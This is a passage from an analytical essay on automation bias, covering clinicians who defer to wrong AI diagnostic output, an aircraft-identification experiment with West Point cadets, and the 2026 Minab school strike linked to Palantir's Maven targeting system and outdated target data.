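Those pilots made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output although other information contradicts it. An error of omission means failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she accepts the software's box round an old scar that an earlier scan would have identified. She makes an error of omission if she misses a tumour because the software did not mark it.

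Jovchevski and colleagues call such a mistake automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. If the scar looked exactly like a tumour and the patient had no earlier scans, a careful colleague without the software might have ordered the same biopsy.

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both kinds of error mainly by attention. A radiologist has limited attention and many scans to read. If the software is nearly always right, checking it rarely reveals an error, so she gives more attention to other work. This saves time on most scans but makes her less likely to notice the rare wrong output. She may even look at the right part of the scan without taking in what is there. Drawing on the same review, Jovchevski and colleagues add that the bias tends to be stronger when software recommends a specific action than when it supports the user's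 own analysis.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who consult it and follow the software anyway. One radiologist might never open the five-year-old scan, while another might see from it that the spot has not changed and still recommend a biopsy because the score is high. They associate the first radiologist's conduct with negligence and object to the second's because she has handed her judgment over to the software. Their argument is moral, but a court could find either radiologist careless. The second's carelessness might be harder to detect, since the hospital's records would show that she had opened the old scan.

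### Counting reversed judgments

Researchers measure automation bias directly by asking a clinician to judge a case alone, showing her the software's output, and letting her judge again. They count the cases in which she changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing incorrect output. The rate depends heavily on what they divide this count by.

The dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues shows how much. The physicians made 736 decisions and were right at first in 521 of them.

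| Reversals counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 changes from right to wrong | All 736 decisions | 3.1% |
| 23 changes from right to wrong | 521 decisions in which the physician was right at first | 4.4% |
| 17 changes from right to wrong after wrong advice | 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the software was wrong | 35.4% |

The count drops to 17 in the last row because the software was correct in the other six cases, so wrong advice can't explain those changes. All three rates are accurate, so a vendor could cite the 3 per cent of decisions in which physicians went from right to wrong, while a patient's lawyer could point out that physicians gave up a correct answer in more than a third of the cases where they had one and the software was wrong. The last rate is the relevant one for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

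A low rate of accepted errors across all decisions may only mean that the software was seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of lung pathology software in which the prediction on the screen was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Even if the pathologists had accepted every wrong prediction, they would have done so in only 2.3 per cent of readings.

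In an older study described in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10 per cent of cases this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. The 25 per cent is a share of wrong readings only, so it is more comparable to the 35.4 per cent in the table than to the 3.1 per cent.

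### Experiments with planted errors

Accurate software makes few mistakes for researchers to study, so some researchers introduce mistakes deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong.

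| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table has no results for unaided reading, so it can't show how many mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own. Still, their accuracy was much lower after wrong suggestions than after correct ones, and even the most experienced group got most of those cases wrong.

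A trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered the original recommendations. The other half were offered a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

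The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Independent physicians scored each participant's diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with the original recommendations and 73.3 per cent with the flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1 per cent with the flawed ones.

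These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so if the whole difference came from the other three, the adjusted drop on those was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it.

The trial did not record physicians' initial diagnoses, so it is unknown how many abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many never had one. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The Jabbour trial did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI, and biased predictions lowered their accuracy well below that baseline.

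### Small shifts across a threshold

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working model that made natural errors. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated it again for the same images, this time with the model's estimate on the screen. The percentage matters because one common method of genetic testing needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

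In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7 per cent), a participant moved from the right side to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

Most participants combined the model's estimate with their own instead of copying it, giving a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the model's. Suppose a pathologist correctly puts a sample at 32 per cent, sees the model's estimate of 14 per cent, and settles halfway at 23. Her compromise puts the sample below the cutoff, so the laboratory may reject it although it was usable.

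Compromise is often a good policy, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. It seems to have worked here too, since the participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But it also produced some of the reversals. A few of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway, because people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer, and the researchers did not ask for a second estimate without the model.

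Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The number of reversals was the same with and without it, 19 out of 280, but the average error in those reversals was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases, the difference could be partly chance. The evidence is stronger that participants moved further towards the model's estimate under time pressure, whether that estimate was right or wrong. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without.

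### Experience, workload, confidence and training

In both imaging experiments, experienced doctors relied less on the software. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four groups, from under five years of experience to over fifteen, and reliance fell by about 0.06 on the same scale from each group to the next. But experience may not stop doctors from missing what the software fails to flag. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

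Workload is harder to study in a laboratory, because a countdown on each image is not much like the pressure on a tired radiologist with forty more scans to read. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

Both doctors and courts can be misled by how confident a doctor feels. Participants who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the model, while those who felt confident after seeing its output relied on it more. Average confidence also rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 after participants saw the model's estimate. If the radiologist later testifies that she was sure the spot was a tumour, some of that certainty may have come from the box, so her certainty is poor evidence that she checked.

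In the trial in Pakistan, a large effect remained after 20 hours of training. Every participant took the course, so the effect might have been larger without it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from earlier experiments that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Changing what appears on the screen may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a gain of 7.6 points from accuracy cues beside each recommendation.

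### Errors corrected and errors introduced

A hospital deciding whether to use the software also has to count the mistakes it prevents. In the dermatology trial, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the software's advice and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. That is nearly five corrections for every new error, although some physicians might have corrected themselves just by thinking again. In the lung pathology trial, 477 readings were wrong without the software and right with it, while wrong predictions caused at most 120 errors.

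In the tumour-cell experiment, by contrast, wrong predictions led to 38 reversals, more than the 29 corrections across the 25 per cent line that followed correct predictions. This is likely because the model was highly accurate on only about half of the images. It had been trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and most of the test images came from other collections. A good test record should warn about this kind of distribution shift.

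The balance between errors corrected and errors introduced can change even if doctors behave the same way. In the dermatology trial, the physician was wrong and the software right in 171 decisions, and the physician switched to the correct answer in 64.3 per cent of them. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right and the software wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 35.4 per cent. If the same physicians moved to a clinic where the software was right and they were wrong in 50 decisions, and the reverse was true in 120, then at the same rates they would correct about 32 errors and introduce about 42.

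Doctors also make errors by rejecting correct advice, and a habit of doing so is called algorithm aversion. The lung pathologists were still wrong in 460 assisted readings. If the researchers judged the pathologists and the software by the same reference diagnosis, the software had displayed a correct prediction in at least 340 of those readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. Urging doctors to be more suspicious of all machine advice could therefore cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

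The best evidence that AI support benefits real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading work.

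The trial also gives evidence on errors of omission. If radiologists had overlooked cancers that the software did not flag, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Some radiologists may still have missed unflagged tumours, but screening with AI support did not miss more cancers overall than screening without it.

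These results would justify a hospital in buying similar software, but they would not excuse a radiologist who accepted a box without looking at the scan. Corrections in other patients' cases do not help a patient whose doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis, and a negligence court would ask whether that doctor took reasonable care in her case.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor can catch the software's mistakes only if she can still do the task without it. In the made-up test of 1,000 lung scans, the software missed 10 of the 100 tumours at the lower threshold, and the radiologist would have to find those herself. If she relied on the software's boxes for years, she might become worse at finding tumours without them.

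A Polish study published in 2025 suggests that doctors can quickly become worse at finding growths on their own after they start using software that helps them. It covered 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their hospitals had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the live picture. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

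The researchers did not assign anyone at random, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been busier, or the rate may already have been falling. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. A lapse of attention seems at least as plausible as lost skill, since a doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when no marks can appear.

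A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After its removal |
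|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse at the end than at the start. Although larger, the Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one. It left out growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the first that a less attentive doctor misses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

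A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will keep or lose their skill. It could find out by having them read some cases without the software and comparing the results over time.

### What written cases and test images leave out

Most of these experiments differ from clinical work in ways that could make the bias look larger or smaller than it is. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A physician with a real patient can ask another question, repeat the examination, order a test or call a colleague. Chanda and colleagues told their participants not to consult books or other people, so they lacked the usual ways of discovering that advice is wrong.

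Nobody in these experiments could be harmed or sued, so participants may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew that researchers were studying them, and frequent errors may have made them more alert. Half of the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial contained errors, while in the lung pathology trial the prediction was wrong about once in 44 readings. If the attention account is right, a doctor who has just seen 43 correct predictions is less likely to examine the next one closely than a participant who has already caught two mistakes.

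Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce and mixed. The study of heart traces suggests that wrong outputs can lead to unnecessary treatment outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, by contrast, reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell from physicians' notes who had used the chatbot's material, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the physicians were not copying the material wholesale. But it is weak evidence of how they responded when the material was wrong, because the researchers compared all the notes, not just those written after a mistake.

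For these reasons, nobody should apply the 7 per cent from the tumour-cell experiment, or the 35 per cent from dermatology, to another hospital. The experiments support the more general conclusion that some competent clinicians will give up correct judgments when software contradicts them, including some who know that it makes mistakes.

### Automation bias as a foreseeable risk

This conclusion matters in law because people who owe a duty of care must guard against risks that they can reasonably foresee. Automation bias is foreseeable, unlike the invisible cracks in the Chesterfield case, because psychologists have documented it for more than thirty years and the FDA warns about it in its guidance. It is enough that some radiologist will probably accept a wrong box, even if the hospital cannot predict which radiologist or which box.

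A hospital's only precaution might be a notice that clinicians must verify every output and remain responsible for the final decision. English judges considered a similar arrangement in *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1953). A window cleaner was standing on an outside sill and holding on to the window frame when the sash came down on his fingers and he fell. His employer argued that an experienced man could look after himself. The House of Lords held the employer liable, because workers often become careless about familiar dangers, and an employer must plan for this rather than leave each worker to devise his own precautions.

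The hospital could fairly reply that radiologists are responsible for their own judgment, since they are highly trained and the law expects them to exercise it independently. It should also be able to trust them to open an old scan. But the physicians in Pakistan were professionals too, with 20 hours of relevant training, and they still did much worse with flawed advice. To follow a notice, doctors must check constantly, even though they will seldom find anything wrong. A notice costs almost nothing and may do some good, but on its own it is weak evidence that the hospital took reasonable care.

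The radiologist's own responsibility depends on what she could realistically have done. A court can expect her to look at the whole scan and open the earlier one, because both are deliberate actions. It can hardly expect her to notice an unconscious influence on her judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call an operator's error automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused it. If the hospital gave her two minutes per scan, it created the conditions in which she was most likely to follow the box.

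A patient would still have to prove causation, and studies of groups help only a little. Even in the 48 dermatology decisions in which the physician was right and the software wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 31 times, so a patient could not use those figures alone to show that the software had probably changed her doctor's mind. She would need evidence of what the radiologist thought before seeing the box, which exists only if the radiologist wrote down an opinion first.

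## How military users respond to recommendations, and the Minab school strike

In 2022, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task, much as the dermatology trial had in a medical one. In their survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The results, published in 2024, showed that people with almost no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, those with a little experience trusted it too much, and those with the most experience judged it more accurately. This pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

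Few of these participants had any connection with the armed forces. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who become army officers when they graduate. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

### The cadet experiment

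In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course to take the survey, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide showed how the two sides' aircraft differed in wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They could still see enough to work out the right answer in the five easier rounds, but not in some of the harder ones.

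After participants gave a first answer, a team member usually suggested an identification, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. Participants then kept or changed their first answer.

| | Cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
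| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate of such switches when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The fourth row of the table is the most useful for judging automation bias, because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and is adjusted for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's, and the margins of error do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 for the public).

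Even that row understates how often people gave up a correct answer, because some participants were already wrong before they saw the advice. If participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the cadets gave up about 11 per cent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

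The practice scores suggest another explanation for the difference. Guessing between two answers gives an average score of 50 per cent, so the public's 52 per cent means that many of them had hardly learned the task. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The cadets may have resisted the AI partly because they were better at recognising aircraft, rather than because they understood AI better. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill rather poorly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of skill.

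The figures on algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret, and they give little evidence about how often either group distrusted good advice. They show both groups rejecting correct advice in almost half of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser. The advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so participants would have had to reject nearly 90 per cent of the correct advice. The likely reason is that Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when somebody switched to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer seems to count as having rejected its advice. The paper describes a restriction to rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds is about what one would expect without that restriction.

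Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). For the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper's tables give higher rates of switching than its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the percentages. An officer should normally give more weight to a well-tested system. In this experiment, however, the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one, so the cadets were responding to a reassuring description that was unrelated to its accuracy.

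West Point's teaching, which includes AI and military decision-making, may not explain why the cadets differed from the public. The cadets knew more about AI and were more doubtful that it was more accurate than humans, but the academy selects its students, the cadets in the study volunteered, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. The public also answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets answered three years later. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but people's habits of accepting advice from software could have changed a great deal in that time.

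The experiment also tested errors of commission but not of omission. The students had ten seconds to compare a drawing with a guide. That task is very different from the work of an officer in a headquarters, who relies on evidence from a dozen other people and may never see the building he recommends for attack. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with experienced officers and with non-commissioned officers.

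### Patriot batteries and a misidentified airliner

The best-known military accidents involving trust in automation happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

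The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes: the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had trained more on general threats than on spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had taught operators to trust the software.

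The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

In all three cases, the crew had the relevant information on a screen and had to decide within minutes whether to believe it. Headquarters staff who plan a bombing campaign usually have more time, but they rely on a much longer chain of records and people.

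### Maven and the evidence from Somalia

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Google worked on it at first but withdrew after its staff protested, and the data company Palantir took over a central part. "Maven" now usually refers to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone pictures, satellite images, radar and other data on one screen and helps military staff find targets and plan strikes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war.

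There is little public evidence on whether AI has made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the use of Maven in Somalia, where American forces received it in December 2017. The article's headline is that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, but its summary makes the weaker claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm.

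The evidence from Somalia does not show that Maven caused more harm, but it does not support a claim that the system protected civilians either. The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the analysis can only compare periods, and other things also changed between them. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent over the next two years. More strikes can increase total deaths even if the average strike becomes safer. If a force carries out 10 strikes that kill one civilian each, and the next year carries out 40 that kill one civilian for every two strikes, total deaths double. The number of deaths is also disputed, because the US military has acknowledged far fewer than Airwars has recorded.

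Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is clearer. In 2019, American forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria when Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

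If Barakat is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people wrongly concluded that it was a threat. Knowing how accurately Maven detects vehicles would not have helped the commander determine who was inside this one.

### How the school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), counts 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts range from more than 150 to 182 (168 pupils and 14 teachers), the figure in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

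The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who describe a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The first failure was that the American targeting database still classified the school's site as military years after the site had changed. The land had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and American intelligence had correctly identified the compound as military. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently finished by 2017. The school operated openly, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play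 markings on the ground.

According to the same investigation, in 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them. The note went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database used for targeting, so the people choosing targets would not see it unless somebody passed it on.

Planners were rushed in the last days of February 2026 because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with many other possible targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier wars, but with Maven they did much of the work in minutes.

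Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the site before the strike. These specialists map where civilians live and work, estimate who will be near a target, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was not compulsory, but the officials say it had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut the teams by about 90 per cent, leaving one of ten people at Centcom, and commanders also chose not to involve the specialists in planning. At an hour per target, one person would have needed 25 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, and even the old staff of ten would have needed two and a half weeks.

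The officials could not say whether such a review would have caught the mistake. If the specialists had consulted only the same database, they would have found the same wrong entry. They would have had a better chance of catching the mistake if they had looked at a recent satellite image or searched for schools in Minab.

### What staff expected Maven to do

The officials say some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The officials do not know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

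Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that users of such tools often have an idea of what the software does that differs from the contract. This is plausible, since few software users read the contract. Palantir had cleared employees at Centcom's headquarters to keep the system running, so Centcom's staff could probably have asked them what the software did.

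Another unnamed source says that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already found some. If so, Palantir could build such a check within months. That does not prove that Palantir had promised one earlier or was careless not to offer one. As in the Chesterfield case, a precaution adopted after an accident is weak evidence that people should have adopted it before.

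Centcom has less excuse for being unaware of the danger of outdated target data, because such data also contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The databases that should have revealed the mistake lacked the embassy's current address.

### Whether humans or AI were to blame

An earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It was written less than three weeks after the attack and draws on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said analysts had failed to notice subtle changes in satellite pictures and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

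Albergotti explains that the compound would have been a deliberate target, which staff select in advance and keep on a list that military lawyers examine. Reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anybody did.

The two accounts agree that people created the classification and failed to correct it, and neither claims that a learning system misidentified a picture of the school as a barracks. They differ on whether reliance on Maven then made people less likely to discover the mistake. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can search far more information than people can. But software that can compare pictures does so only if somebody has set it up to do so or requests it, so its ability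 to find the school doesn't help a planner who wrongly assumes that the comparison has already been done.

The September account deserves more weight on this issue because its sources took part in the inquiry, though they still had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. Officials who opposed the staff cuts might stress the missing review, and Centcom's staff might prefer to blame confusing software rather than their own haste. Several news outlets have repeated the finding of over-reliance on AI, including Zee News in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but they all credit the same Bloomberg investigation and so add no independent evidence.

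| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have; the findings of the UN investigators; testimony by Centcom's commander linking the damage to an American strike | Well supported, although Washington has not formally accepted responsibility |
| The site had visibly changed by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images | Established |
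| The target data was out of date | Unnamed officials, in reports since March 2026 | Probably true, but the Pentagon has published no document that confirms it |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials | Unconfirmed |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials; other reports of the staff cuts | The cuts are better supported than the missing review |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials in the inquiry | Unconfirmed, and nobody has explained why they expected it |
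| Maven should have flagged the data | Palantir denies that this was its responsibility | Disputed |

The Pentagon's own report could resolve several of these points, but ABC Color reported on 27 November 2026 that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised transparency in May, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the 3 November congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on.

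Members of Congress have tried to make the Pentagon release its report on the strike. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and a Senate draft has a similar aim. The Pentagon could still delay release under such a rule if it can keep calling the investigation incomplete. In a letter to Hegseth on 8 October, published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026), lawmakers complained that after more than six months the department had neither released its findings nor publicly acknowledged responsibility.

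### The United Nations finding

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators found no evidence of military use of the school. In their view, the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the law of armed conflict requires. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they considered the school building the intended point of impact and therefore ruled out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base.

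According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the Americans had struck the building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which is a finding of recklessness rather than carelessness. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account in one respect, because a planner who sincerely believed that Maven had checked the data might have been negligent but was not necessarily aware of a substantial risk.

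The mission may be right about the United States as a whole, even if no single planner knew enough to be reckless. The 2019 analyst, if the report is correct, knew that the site had changed but did not choose the targets. The planners who chose them may not have known. Senior commanders knew that their staff had to finalise a very long list quickly and with almost no civilian-harm specialists, though it is unclear whether any of them knew that the data on this site was old. A state can be held responsible for what its agencies collectively knew, but a criminal court would have to establish what each defendant knew, with stronger proof than the reasonable grounds on which the mission relied.

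According to The Straits Times, the mission also found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The officials' published account does not include this. If it is true, the old classification explains only part of the mistake, because someone with a fresh report that a commander was in a particular building would have had a specific reason to look at a current picture of it.

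The American government rejected the findings. A White House spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the United States had left the Human Rights Council over what it regarded as anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. Neither response, as reported, addressed the finding about verification. President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack. In June he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

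The absence of intent matters for some criminal charges, but the complaint about precautions does not depend on intent. Amnesty International had already concluded in March that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions. The mission's report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use its evidence later. Relatives of the dead have sued the United States for compensation in an Iranian court, which held the first hearing in late November.

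### A mistaken belief about what the system checked

According to the officials, the error at Minab came from a database that people maintained, whereas in the medical trials and the cadet experiment, people accepted wrong answers that the software itself had produced. Maven's ranking of the site may have been sensible for an active base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Some staff then seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the information was current.

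The absence of a warning is evidence that a target file is up to date only if the software would have flagged an outdated one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target files are out of date. If the software compares every file with recent pictures and flags 18 of the 20, with no false alarms, only 2 of the remaining 982 files are out of date, or about 0.2 per cent. If it makes no such comparison, all 1,000 files pass without a flag and 2 per cent are out of date. An unflagged file looks the same to a planner in both cases, but the risk that it is out of date is about ten times higher in the second.

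This resembles an error of omission, but such errors usually involve a system that misses a problem it was supposed to detect. Palantir denies that Maven had this task. If Palantir is right, Maven could have passed an accuracy test, and a more accurate model would not have saved the school.

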